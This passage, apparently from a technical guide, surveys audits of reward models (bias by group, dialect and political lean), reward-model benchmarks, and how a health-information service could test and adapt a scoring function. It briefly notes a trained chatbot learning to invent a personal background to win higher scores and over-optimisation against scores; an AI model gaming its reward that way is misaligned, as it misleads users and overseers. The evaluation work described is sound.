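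The Bradley-Terry score of a refusal is then about 0.30 lower than that of compliance. At the optimum with $\beta=0.1$, a policy that originally refused half of such requests would refuse about 5% of them. The developer may have added HH-RLHF to make the model safer, but the mixture would favor compliance over refusal once LMArena supplied more than about a fifth of the pairs.

A real reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it might learn to favour compliance on requests that resemble LMArena's and refusal on those that resemble HH-RLHF's. Its behaviour would then depend on which dataset the deployer's prompts resemble. In either case, a developer should judge each dataset's influence by counting the pairs whose responses differ on the disputed feature, rather than by the dataset's overall size.

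When two datasets disagree on a feature that matters, the developer can drop or relabel the relevant pairs in one of them, but it first has to know which dataset its target group agrees with. Finding out takes fewer labels than training does. If the group dislikes refusals as much as LMArena's voters do, about 80 relevant pairs, each judged by a different person, would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If the group's preference is as weak as the one in HH-RLHF, the same chance of detection would require about 400 pairs.

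## Testing whose views a reward model rewards

A deployer that has a reward model but not its training labels can still learn something about the model's values by scoring texts with it and comparing the scores with the views of known groups. Surveys are an obvious source of texts because pollsters have already recorded how different groups answered the same questions.

### From scores to survey answers

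In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models this way, including PairRM, which supplied SimPO's first labels, and UltraRM, from the team behind UltraFeedback. The main source was OpinionQA, which contains 493 Pew survey questions with answers from 60 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age, income and religion. One question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years, with four options from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen".

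The reward model scores each option $c$ as an answer to the question $q$. Elle then converts the scores into a distribution, as if the model were a population of respondents:

$$D_M(c\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The alignment between the model and a group $G$ is

$$A(D_M,D_G)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{d\big(D_M(q),D_G(q)\big)}{d_{\max}}\right),$$

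where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_G(q)$ is the share of the group that chose each option, $d$ is a distance between distributions and $d_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. Identical distributions give 1. For OpinionQA's ordered options, Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far probability would have to move along the scale. Mistaking "definitely" for "probably" therefore costs less than mistaking it for "definitely not".

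Elle also compared the models with PRISM's participants, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. Overall alignment ranged from 0.732 for a reward model called Beaver to 0.930 for one built on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. PRISM is not well suited to this method, because participants wrote their own prompts and few answers have more than one rater.

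On OpinionQA, different reward models put the groups in a similar order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with family incomes below $30,000 better than people with strong political views. Correlations were high for income (0.91) and political party (0.83) but low for ethnicity (0.30) and US citizenship (0.05). Citizenship has only two groups, so 0.05 means that in 11 of the 21 pairs of models, both models were closer to the same group, about as many as expected by chance. On PRISM the correlations for different traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.66, so the evidence for a shared ordering comes mainly from OpinionQA, the American survey.

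### What the alignment figure measures

The alignment figure depends heavily on how far apart a model's scores are. Suppose 60% of a group choose the first of two options and 40% the second. The table shows how closely four possible reward models align with the group, measured by Jensen-Shannon distance.

| First option's score minus the second's | Implied split | Alignment with the 60–40 group |
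|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 48–52 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 50–50 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 52–48 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 95–5 | 0.62 |

The model that correctly favours the majority's choice by a wide margin has much lower alignment than both the model with no opinion and the model that ranks the options the wrong way round. Its low alignment of 0.62 is partly fair, since a 95–5 split does overstate the majority. But dividing all its scores and $\beta$ by 10 would produce exactly the same trained policy and raise the alignment to 0.98.

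This probably explains some of the gap between 0.930 and 0.732. Elle found that the choice of reward model affected alignment much more than the choice of group, which is what differences in score scale would produce. To compare models more fairly, a deployer could first divide each model's scores by a constant chosen to bring that model as close as possible to the whole sample. A deployer could also ignore the distributions and count the pairs of options that the model and the group rank in opposite order.

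This problem affects the ordering of groups less, because each model uses one scale for everybody. However, a model that scores the options almost equally will align better with groups whose members disagree with each other. On four ordered options, a model that scores every option equally has an alignment of 0.93 with a group split 30–30–20–20, but 0.65 with a group split 70–20–5–5, whichever end of the scale the second group prefers. People with strong political views may therefore rank low because they agree more with each other, and several reward models could rank groups in the same order without favouring any of the same opinions. Ranking the groups by their distance from a flat distribution would show how much of the pattern this effect explains.

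### Equal rankings don't guarantee equal models

Elle gives the ordering more weight than the alignment figures, arguing that training with any two reward models that encode the same preference rankings gives the same outcome. This is right for some uses, such as best-of-n and SimPO's recipe, which depend only on the order of the scores.

Two reward models can rank a pair of answers identically but produce different policies, because reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score difference. If $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives both answers equally often, then by the formula for the optimal policy, a score difference of 0.1 produces a policy that gives the higher-scoring answer 52% of the time. With a difference of 3, the policy gives that answer 95% of the time.

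GRPO, the reinforcement learning method Ali and colleagues used in their experiments, standardises the scores of the answers sampled for each prompt. This removes the scores' overall scale but keeps their relative spacing. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0, 1 and 10, and another scores them 0, 9 and 10. Training makes the middle answer less likely under the first model, where its score is below average, and more likely under the second, where it is above average.

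Elle's argument also moves from rankings of answers to rankings of groups. Two reward models can both be closer to Southerners' views than to Northeasterners' and still disagree about which answer to a question is better. So even if two models rank the groups in the same order, training with one may not have the same effect as training with the other.

### Describing the target group in the prompt

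Describing the target group in the prompt may not correct a reward model that favors the wrong views, though it is the simplest remedy to try. Elle tested three kinds of description: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the trait with the group's answer filled in. None reliably brought the scores closer to the group's views, and most models matched the group better without a description. The effects were small, at 0.06 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no effect. Preference datasets probably contain few prompts that describe the user and few labels that depend on the description, so reward models have had little chance to learn how to use one.

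Elle also tested stereotypes with BBQ, a set of questions about short scenes. In one scene, a Christian and a Muslim flee after a bombing, and some versions add that the Christian confessed. The reward models showed no common pattern. Beaver never gave its highest score to "unknown". With that option removed, it scored the stereotyped answer higher 50% of the time when that answer was correct and 60% of the time when it was wrong. Because Beaver followed the stereotype more often when the text contradicted it, it was probably misreading the text, and some of its apparent prejudice may be due to poor comprehension.

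### The same answer for a different user

Other researchers change one detail of a text and check whether the score changes. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of requests that differed only in whether they described a person as Black or white, or as female or male. This detail shouldn't affect the answers to the requests they used, such as one for cooking instructions. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 then scored the same answers with both versions of each request. The score was higher with the white version in 69.0% of comparisons and with the male version in 73.8%, with an average advantage of about 0.24 in each case.

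Most of that advantage has no effect on training, which compares answers to the same prompt, but a smaller part does matter. Answers that the policy had written for the white version gained 0.331 from being scored under it, while answers written for the Black version gained only 0.153. If $x_w$ and $x_b$ are the two prompts and $y_w$ and $y_b$ are answers written for them, then on average

$$\big[r(x_w,y_w)-r(x_w,y_b)\big]-\big[r(x_b,y_w)-r(x_b,y_b)\big]=0.331-0.153=0.178.$$

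Any constant advantage cancels here, so the 0.178 for race means that the reward model's preference between the two answers depends on the race in the prompt. The difference for gender is 0.291. If a pair of answers had the average difference for race, then at the optimum with $\beta=0.1$ the odds of $y_w$ over $y_b$ would be about six times higher for the white version of the prompt. The answers contained no words for race or gender that could explain these differences.

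Demir and colleagues confirmed that training can pass such preferences from a reward model to a policy. They used GRPO and the Skywork reward model to train a small Qwen model that initially treated the groups alike. Its answers became more helpful, but they also differed more between groups. The paper's best remedy scores the answers written for both groups under the same prompt and penalises any gap between their average scores. This slowed the growth of the differences but did not prevent it.

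The same reasoning weakens a broader audit. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, had eight reward models, including ArmoRM, score expert-written research abstracts from eight fields. Every model's average scores differed between fields, which the researchers interpret as unfairness between occupational groups. But each abstract answered a different prompt, so the scores aren't comparable. The researchers tried to adjust for the models' different scales by dividing each model's largest gap between fields by its average score. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores changes that ratio, and the ratios ranged from −112% to 263%.

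### An answer that names its author's group

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, mentioned the group in the answer instead of the prompt. They trained reward models on Reddit votes and on HH-RLHF, then compared the models' scores for copies of one answer with different opening sentences.

The main example is a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal-advice forum. It preferred an answer beginning "I am a woman" to the same answer without that opening in 98.8% of cases, and to the same answer beginning "I am a man" in 90.5%. It preferred "I am black" to "I am white" in 79.4%. The opening could also outweigh the content. The model normally picked the better of two answers 79% of the time, but only 61% when the worse answer began with "I am a woman" and the better one had no added opening.

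Reward models trained on HH-RLHF, by contrast, scored answers higher without a personal introduction, and they tended to score "I am white" above "I am black". Language models wrote the answers in HH-RLHF, so a personal introduction would have been out of place. On Reddit, a commenter who mentions being a woman may be about to share relevant experience, which voters may reward.

This preference seems to come more from the training data than from the base model. Before training, the base models favoured different groups when the researchers asked them which copy was better. After training on Reddit votes, the reward models all tended to favour women and Black people. The preference for agency or communion, by contrast, persisted through tens of thousands of comparisons. Reddit comments probably contain many personal introductions, so a reward model can learn a preference about them from the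 votes.

A chatbot is unlikely to announce that it is a woman, so these percentages measure how easily the score changes, not the effect on users. A more practical risk is that a chatbot trained on such scores would learn to invent a personal background, because on the Reddit data, responses with any of the introductions tended to score higher than responses without one.

To remedy this, Kumar and colleagues added three copies of each training comparison with randomly chosen introductions, keeping the original label. This greatly reduced the introductions' effect on accuracy and lowered accuracy on unaltered answers only slightly. Training with introductions about race also partly protected against the effect of introductions about gender, and vice versa.

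### Dialect

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American English. They used rule-based programs to translate 1,843 non-code prompts and their answer pairs from RewardBench out of mainstream American English. Every reward model picked the answer labelled as better less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. When the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN, but it scored the answer with the PIN higher when the request read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

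Some of the drop may come from the translation. In earlier checks of the rules for pronunciation spellings, linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for sounding natural. Unusual spelling of any kind might contribute to the drop, and a comparison with equally odd text in no particular dialect would help separate that effect from the effect of the dialect.

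The translation affects the results even more when the reward model compares two versions of the same answer. On the translated pairs, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's $d$) between 0.44 and 1.03. On 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two favoured neither. These texts had no prompts and look little like chatbot answers, so they aren't a clean test either. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on African American English is therefore stronger than the evidence that they score it lower.

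Even when the prompt was in African American English, every model scored an answer in mainstream English higher than one translated into the dialect. This may not be a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A deployer with many such users would have to ask them which they prefer.

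### Political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested the political preferences of reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on one topic and similar in style and length. Three open reward models, including UltraRM, scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. In the paper's regression, the lean was strongest on climate change and animal rights, and taxation was the only listed topic where the right-leaning statements scored slightly higher.

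The researchers then asked whether the lean came from subjective preference labels. They trained new reward models from three sizes of Pythia on four datasets of true and false statements, after removing the few political statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements still scored higher. A simple model using only short runs of words showed a similar lean on one of the four datasets but not on the others, so writing style explains only part of the result, and Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

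GPT-3.5 may have written one side more persuasively. The reward models also scored statements, not answers to a user's question. On climate, a left-leaning statement may be closer to the scientific consensus, so a reward model that rewarded accuracy would score it higher. A deployer could check for this by writing pairs of statements that are both factually correct and differ only in the values they express.

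Both this study and Elle's tested UltraRM. Its left lean here is compatible with the survey results, because the survey measure can miss such a lean. A model can consistently prefer one side's statements by a small margin and still produce nearly flat distributions, which match divided groups best.

### Agreement with a group and favour towards it

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, audited reward models on nine traits, including age, gender and ethnicity. They distinguished differences in how well a model agrees with each group's choices from differences in how it scores answers associated with each group. A reward model could score answers by older and younger people equally and still predict older people's choices badly. They found significant gaps between groups and proposed a method to reduce them. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness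 Aware Reward Optimization*, add constraints to training that require the reward model to treat groups alike under one of three formal definitions of fairness.

Measuring a reward model's agreement with a group's choices is closer to what a deployer needs, because it roughly measures how far the scoring function is from the target group's preferences. Equal agreement across groups is a separate goal. The deployer of a service for retired people could reasonably choose a reward model that predicts older users' choices well and younger users' choices badly, but the deployer of a general chatbot could not.

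### Unstable surveys

Surveys of chat models are often considered unreliable. Röttger and colleagues reported in 2024, according to Elle, that the models often refuse to answer, give invalid replies or change their answers when the format changes. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values: that a result reflects the model and not the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They concluded that current survey methods have significant limitations.

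Reward models avoid part of the first problem because they can't refuse and they give the same text the same score each time. The wording and order of the options could still affect the scores. Elle tried many formats on one survey question and found no significant difference in how the models ranked the options, but that is weak evidence about the other 492 questions. Elle's attempts at steering suggest that reward models do no better than chat models on the third assumption.

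Tests that compare two answers to the same prompt are more reliable. Anything the format adds to both scores cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, and an average over many pairs depends little on any one wording. The part of Demir and colleagues' result that remains after this subtraction is probably the most reliable finding here, because it uses realistic requests and answers that a model wrote. The dialect test is also repeatable, but its result depends on the translation rules, and the political test's result depends on how GPT-3.5 portrayed each side.

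None of these designs solves the second problem, which is whether a result carries over to other subjects. Exhaustive token search avoids having to choose candidate answers, but its results still depend on the question. Good results on one kind of test may also not carry over to another. One method Demir and colleagues used to train a policy made its next-word probabilities similar for both groups. The method did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests of bias but much worse than their best method on full answers.

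There is some evidence that tests of reward models can predict results after training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2026) introduces a benchmark covering ten cultures and finds that reward models that score higher on it tend to do better on later tests of cultural alignment in several languages. But a deployer's users may differ from the average member of their culture, and their requests may be quite unlike those in a benchmark. A good result on a public test is therefore only a reason to try the reward model on the deployer's own test set.

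## Choosing a scoring function for one deployment

A deployer choosing a scoring function usually starts with a public leaderboard, which ranks reward models and AI judges by how often they pick the answer labeled correct from a small set. The ranking's usefulness depends on who decided which answers were correct.

### What the public rankings measure

The research institute Ai2 released the first such leaderboard, *RewardBench*, in March 2024. It consists of 2,985 labelled answer pairs. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many items reuse answers from older chat benchmarks. Others pair working code with buggy code, or test whether a reward model prefers a refusal when a request should be refused. Ai2 looked for differences between the paired answers that anyone could verify, such as a bug or a factual error.

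*RewardBench 2*, the 2025 successor, is harder. Most items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%, and about 70% of the prompts come from real conversations that no earlier benchmark had used. The researchers used a different method in each of six areas to decide which answers were correct. For factual questions, GPT-4o and Claude had to agree on which answer was accurate. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checked the text. For mathematics, the researchers took the answer that most models reached and checked every item by hand. For safety, GPT-4o applied written criteria, again with a manual check. In the "focus" area, the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt and so miss the point of the original. The "ties" area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward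 model scores every right answer above any wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

The benchmark's makers deliberately avoided contested questions. For example, they dropped subjective matters and underspecified requests from the safety items because people disagree about how a model should handle them. This makes the benchmark fairer as a general test, but these are the kind of question on which a deployer's target group is most likely to differ from other people.

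Clinicians at a health-information service may want more caution than general annotators do. Suppose a user writes, "I've had a headache for three days. Can I keep taking ibuprofen?" One answer is yes, within the limit on the packet. Another adds questions about kidney disease, pregnancy and blood thinners, and a list of symptoms that need a doctor. Neither answer contains a false statement, and the question leaves out most of what a clinician would want to know. A reward model's high rank on RewardBench 2 is little help in predicting which answer it would favour.

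The leading scores are also close together. The version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported 85.0 for an AI judge that follows a written procedure and looks up only the criteria and checks it needs for each item. The same language model scored 81.1 as an ordinary judge, and 77.7 when the researchers pasted extra evaluation material into its prompt. With reference material specific to each item, the new judge reached 86.0. The final score is a plain average over the six areas, three of which have fewer than 200 items, so its 95% margin is about two points either way, well above the 0.9-point gap between Skywork-Reward-V2 and the new judge without that reference material.

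Scores for separate areas are more informative than a combined score. Skywork's 84.1 combines 98.4 on focus and 96.7 on safety with 66.3 on precise instructions. Chen and colleagues also report results from IF-RewardBench, a separate test of following instructions, where 0 means no relation to the correct ranking of answers and 1 means perfect agreement. Skywork's model scored 0.13 overall and 0.04 when the instructions came from a system prompt, the standing text a deployer uses to set up its model. An ordinary AI judge scored 0.41 and 0.29. A service that puts its rules on caution in a system prompt could therefore do badly with a reward model near the top of the best-known leaderboard.

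### Benchmarks that allow for different preferences

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model can adapt to what a user wants. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 questions, varying traits such as formality, detail and technicality. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each answer, designed so that only that answer fits. For example, a terse, formal answer about armed robbery goes with a request for a legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation for teenagers.

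The best of 24 scoring functions picked the fitting answer from a pair 70% of the time, and from all four answers 49% of the time. The scoring functions also ranked differently than on RewardBench 2. For example, the Qwen3-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2 beat the Llama-based one by 70.0% to 68.0% on pairs, but trails it by 78.4 to 84.1 on RewardBench 2. When the researchers phrased the same request in three ways, the Qwen-based reward model ranked the four answers identically only 58% of the time. A much larger AI judge, which had to rank all four at once, did so 16% of the time.

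AI models wrote all the prompts and answers in RMGAP, so results may differ for real users' requests. A more basic limitation for the health service is that every prompt indicates which style the user wants, whereas the clinicians want a cautious answer for the person with the headache, who doesn't ask for one.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing unstated preferences. Gemini 3 Flash wrote pairs of answers, one that met criteria for what an individual user wanted and one that avoided them. The best scoring function, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the answer that met the criteria in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. But in this test the scoring functions received no information about the user, so any accuracy above 50% must have come from qualities that appeal to people generally. Human raters did find the answers that avoided the criteria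 slightly less helpful, rating them about 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.9 for the answers that met them.

A third approach doesn't assume a single right answer. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, had the same 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The researchers chose many borderline prompts, including one about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% with interactions between traits. The benchmark covers requests, not answers, so the health service can't use it to choose a reward model. But its design is worth copying because everyone rated every prompt, so differences between raters can't come from having seen different prompts.

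### Whether a high rank predicts a good trained model

Benchmark rankings predict best-of-n results fairly well when the task has a right answer. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose from 16 answers per prompt, mostly on mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction-following. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. The models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among a few top models with similar scores.

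In training, however, a higher-scoring reward model did not always produce a better policy. The researchers trained the same initial policy using PPO with each of 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced weak policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Policies performed much worse when the reward model came from a different base model or had trained on different kinds of prompts, even if it had a top score. The researchers advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the leading model itself.

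Several other findings point the same way:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among top models, a higher score on the first RewardBench went with worse results after training.
- *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy with two AI judges that had similar benchmark results. The policy's reward rose steadily with both, but its performance kept improving with one judge and collapsed with the other.
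- Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, studied scoring functions for images and text. Two that tied on a benchmark differed by 6.4 points in detecting invented details. Retraining one on the policy's own mistakes made the policy's captions more accurate but lowered the scoring function's results on every benchmark.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy counts all errors equally, even though some do little harm, such as confusing two answers that the policy hardly ever writes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each error by its likely effect on training. This weighted measure usually predicts the trained model's performance better than accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

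There is little evidence that benchmarks of personal preferences predict how well a reward model will perform in later use. Zhou and Li did not train any policies. Ma and colleagues say their benchmark correlates strongly with later performance, but their rank correlations across six reward models were 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for training. With six models, a rank correlation has to be close to 0.9 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A deployer can reasonably use public rankings to rule out weak candidates, but it needs its own test to choose among the rest.

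### Building a test from the deployer's own prompts

The health service first names its target group. Suppose it decides that clinicians should judge how cautious an answer should be and patients should judge whether it is clear. These are separate tests, and averaging their results would hide any conflict between them. The following paragraphs cover the clinicians' test.

Next, the service samples prompts from real use and removes personal details. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models, especially those that output only a number, become less reliable on unfamiliar subjects and formats, so invented or borrowed prompts could give a misleading result. A random sample would contain few questions about chest pain or drug interactions, so the service takes extra prompts on such topics and records how common they are in real use to correct the averages later.

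The deployer then needs two answers to each prompt that differ in caution and little else. Its own model can write several answers together at different levels of caution, as in Zhang and colleagues' method for Community Alignment. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, and using one model for all the answers also avoids this bias. In some pairs the more cautious answer should be the worse one, for example because it sends someone with a mild cold to hospital, so that a function that always favours warnings doesn't score highly.

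Several clinicians label each pair, and the service keeps every label. With 400 pairs and six labels each, 48 clinicians would label 50 pairs apiece. At 90 seconds per pair, the labeling would take about 60 hours in total. All the clinicians could also label a small common set, which would show whether groups such as pharmacists and family doctors have different preferences.

The service can then score the same answers with every candidate, including public reward models, AI judges with different instructions and, if it has the weights, the implicit score of a DPO-trained model. The service should give AI judges each pair in both orders, and RMGAP's results are a reason to repeat some prompts in different words. If audits of a candidate's training data or its treatment of different groups have raised a concern, the test should include pairs that address it.

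### How well people agree

A candidate's agreement rate means little until the service knows how often clinicians agree with each other. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure is sometimes a useful yardstick, but it isn't the most that a scoring function could achieve. If a share $m$ of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair, two people picked at random agree with probability

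$$m^2+(1-m)^2,$$

while a function that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person with probability $m$. If every pair had the same split, 73% agreement between people would mean $m\approx 0.84$, so a perfect function would agree with individuals 84% of the time. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest evenly divided, the maximum would be only 73%. Other patterns fall between these limits.

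With six labels per pair, the service can measure a human benchmark. The majority answer of five clinicians serves as the reference, and the sixth clinician's answer is compared with it. Suppose the sixth clinician matches the majority on 80% of pairs. A scoring function that matches the same majorities on 70% of pairs is then 10 points short of a typical clinician. The service should treat pairs on which the five split three to two separately, since picking the minority's answer there is hardly an error.

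### How many pairs are enough

For a function that agrees with the clinicians on 70% of 400 pairs, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{400}}\approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5 points either way. Halving the margin would take 1,600 pairs. Extra labels on the same pairs make the reference answers more reliable, but they don't count as extra pairs.

Suppose candidate A is a highly ranked public reward model and candidate B is an AI judge using criteria that the clinicians wrote. They pick different answers on 100 of the 400 pairs, and B is right on 60 of these. The other 300 pairs have no effect on the gap between them. B's lead and its 95% margin are

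$$\frac{60-40}{400}=5\text{ points},\qquad \frac{1.96}{400}\sqrt{100-\frac{(60-40)^2}{400}}\approx 4.9\text{ points}.$$

Two equally good functions would produce a split at least as uneven as 60–40 about 6% of the time, so the lead is barely distinguishable from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of this size, the service would need about 195 pairs on which the candidates differ, or about 780 pairs overall.

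Both candidates can score all 780 pairs first, so that clinicians need to label only the pairs on which the candidates disagree. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, apply a similar idea to training data, where labels from medical experts are expensive. Their method concentrates on pairs for which it is still unclear from the current estimate which answer people prefer. Labeling only the disagreements is an efficient way to compare A with B, but measuring how often either agrees with clinicians in general still takes a random sample.

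Testing many candidates also tends to inflate the winner's score. If ten equally good functions each had independent errors on 400 pairs, the top scorer would appear about 3.5 points better than it really was. Real candidates share many errors, which reduces the effect, but the service should still retest the winner on pairs not used to choose it.

A breakdown by topic may matter more than the overall lead. Suppose the results look like this:

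| Topic | Pairs | A right | B right | Only A right | Only B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and urgent symptoms | 100 | 48 | 75 | 9 | 36 |
| Everything else | 300 | 212 | 205 | 31 | 24 |
| All | 400 | 260 | 280 | 40 | 60 |

On questions about medicines and urgent symptoms, A does no better than guessing and B leads by 27 points, a gap that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tests. On all other questions, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if medicines and urgent symptoms make up only 5% of real questions, weighting the results by traffic gives A 69.5% and B 68.7%. A service that looked only at this average would choose A, the worse function for its purpose. The service has to decide for itself how much more a mistake about chest pain matters than one about a cold, because agreement rates don't measure how serious a mistake is.

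The service should choose its topics and groups before it sees the results, because at least one of twenty arbitrary breakdowns will probably look significant by chance. Results for small groups are also imprecise. With 40 pairs, a result of 70% has a margin of error of 14 points, so a sample that size can reveal a serious failure but not a modest one.

### Trying the function on the deployer's own model

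The test pairs contain answers written to differ in caution, which may not resemble what the service's model normally produces. Before relying on a function, the service can test it with best-of-n sampling. The model writes 16 answers to each of 200 new prompts, A and B each select the answer they score highest, and clinicians compare the selected answers without knowing which function chose them. The clinicians also see an answer picked at random, since a function that does no better than random choice isn't worth using.

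For some prompts, the clinicians should read all 16 answers and pick the best themselves. If even that answer isn't cautious enough, the problem is the model, not the scoring function. If nearly all 16 are good, the test can't show which candidate scoring function is better. Chen and colleagues had this problem with a set of school mathematics problems, where an ordinary AI judge picked a correct answer 97.7% of the time and a perfect judge would have picked one 97.9% of the time.

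Reading the winning answers can also reveal biases that agreement rates don't show. B might give higher scores to answers that repeat every warning on the packet, or that mention a doctor in the first line whatever the question. The service can repeat the test with 4, 16 and 64 samples to see whether over-optimisation occurs.

Reading 200 winning answers is a weak check for rare failures. If clinicians find no dangerous answers among them, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 150 dangerous answers a day at 10,000 questions a day. The service also needs a separate set of prompts to test for foreseeable dangers, and a way for users and staff to report others.

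The results also apply only to the users and model that the service tested. News about a weight-loss drug could bring in thousands of people with questions unlike any in the sample, and a new version of the model could write kinds of answers that neither function has scored. Checking a new sample of perhaps 100 pairs every few months would detect a large drop in agreement, but not a small one.

Success in best-of-n is also limited evidence about training. Choosing the best of $n$ answers changes the model's distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most

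$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 3.2 for 64. In the earlier example of the flattering answer, training with $\beta=0.1$ produced a divergence of about 6.4. Best-of-n would need about 1,700 samples to go that far. A service that plans to train on B's scores should therefore begin with a short trial run, save the model at intervals, and have clinicians compare the saved versions.

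## Changing a scoring function to fit the deployer

In the health service's test, the best candidate scoring function agreed with the clinicians on 70% of pairs, while a typical clinician matched colleagues on 80%. Another public scoring function might not close that gap, since none was built for this service. The service can instead change a function it already has. The methods differ in how many labels they need, whether the deployer needs the model's weights, and how easily anyone can see what changed. Whichever method it uses, the service has to keep the 400 test pairs out of the fitting, or the next test will overstate the improvement.

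### Further training on the deployer's own labels

The most direct method is to continue training a finished reward model on pairs that the target group has labelled. If several clinicians judged each pair, the service can train on the share of votes each response received, as Fang and colleagues do, instead of on the majority's choice. When four of six clinicians prefer one response, this training moves the score difference towards $\log 2\approx 0.69$, whereas training on the majority label would keep increasing it.

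A few thousand labels may be enough to adapt a scoring function. *GRAM* (2025) adapted a general reward model to judging summaries and found that 3,000 task labels worked about as well as 92,000. *GFRIEND* (2025) trained a reward model on about 3,000 pairs from a public dataset of 80,000, and it sometimes matched public reward models trained on the full set. At 90 seconds a pair, 3,000 labels would take clinicians 75 hours. Both results concern fairly common preferences, so teaching a model a specialised idea of caution could take more labels.

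A deployer with only a few hundred labels can use them to train a labeller. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) ran up to 500 labelled pairs through a language model and recorded the numbers its middle layers produced. Using these numbers, they fitted a simple linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. They then used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs and trained a policy on those labels. This worked better than training directly on the original labels, and in most settings it was competitive with training on 50 to 100 times as many.

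The classifier's labels were noisy. With the smallest model, they matched the original labels on 58% of HH-RLHF pairs, 62% of UltraFeedback pairs and 75% of pairs in a third dataset. Random errors only weaken the training signal, but if the classifier consistently mistakes length for quality, a model trained on 50,000 of its labels will learn that mistake thoroughly. Another language model judged the trained policies, so the wins don't show that any particular group of people would prefer their answers.

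Galatolo and Beloucif found that, on PRISM, chosen and rejected answers had distinct average representations in a model that had only been pretrained. The distinction shrank or disappeared in the preference-trained version. A deployer whose target group differs from the usual annotators may therefore do better to fit such a classifier to a model that has only been pretrained.

### What narrow training can damage

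Further training can change preferences that the new labels don't cover. Puri and Prakash found that after training on 1,000 labels that rewarded only politeness, their reward model scored harmful advice above sound advice in 22% of medical test pairs, up from none before the training.

Their plausible explanation is that a preference for politeness may have carried over to the harmful answers in the test, because the polite answers tended to be less specific and the harmful ones tended to be more reassuring. A health service that asked patients to label answers for warmth could make the same mistake.

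The training also compressed the scores. The average gap between sound and harmful advice fell from about 37 points to 3 after the politeness training. Most of this compression happened early, since in a similar run on harmful medical pairs the gap had already fallen to about 8 points after 10 of 63 steps. On RewardBench 2, the spread of scores became three to six times smaller. A developer who kept the same $\beta$ in the next stage would therefore put much less pressure on the policy, and might wrongly conclude that the new labels had little effect.

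A general benchmark can miss this kind of damage. When Puri and Prakash marked harmful medical advice as preferred, the reward model's preference between sound and harmful advice reversed, but its overall RewardBench 2 score fell only from 83.8 to 78.5, still above the score of an unmodified reward model from the same developer. The safety score fell by 11 points, which is a clearer warning, but a deployer couldn't tell from it that the model's preference on everyday advice had completely reversed.

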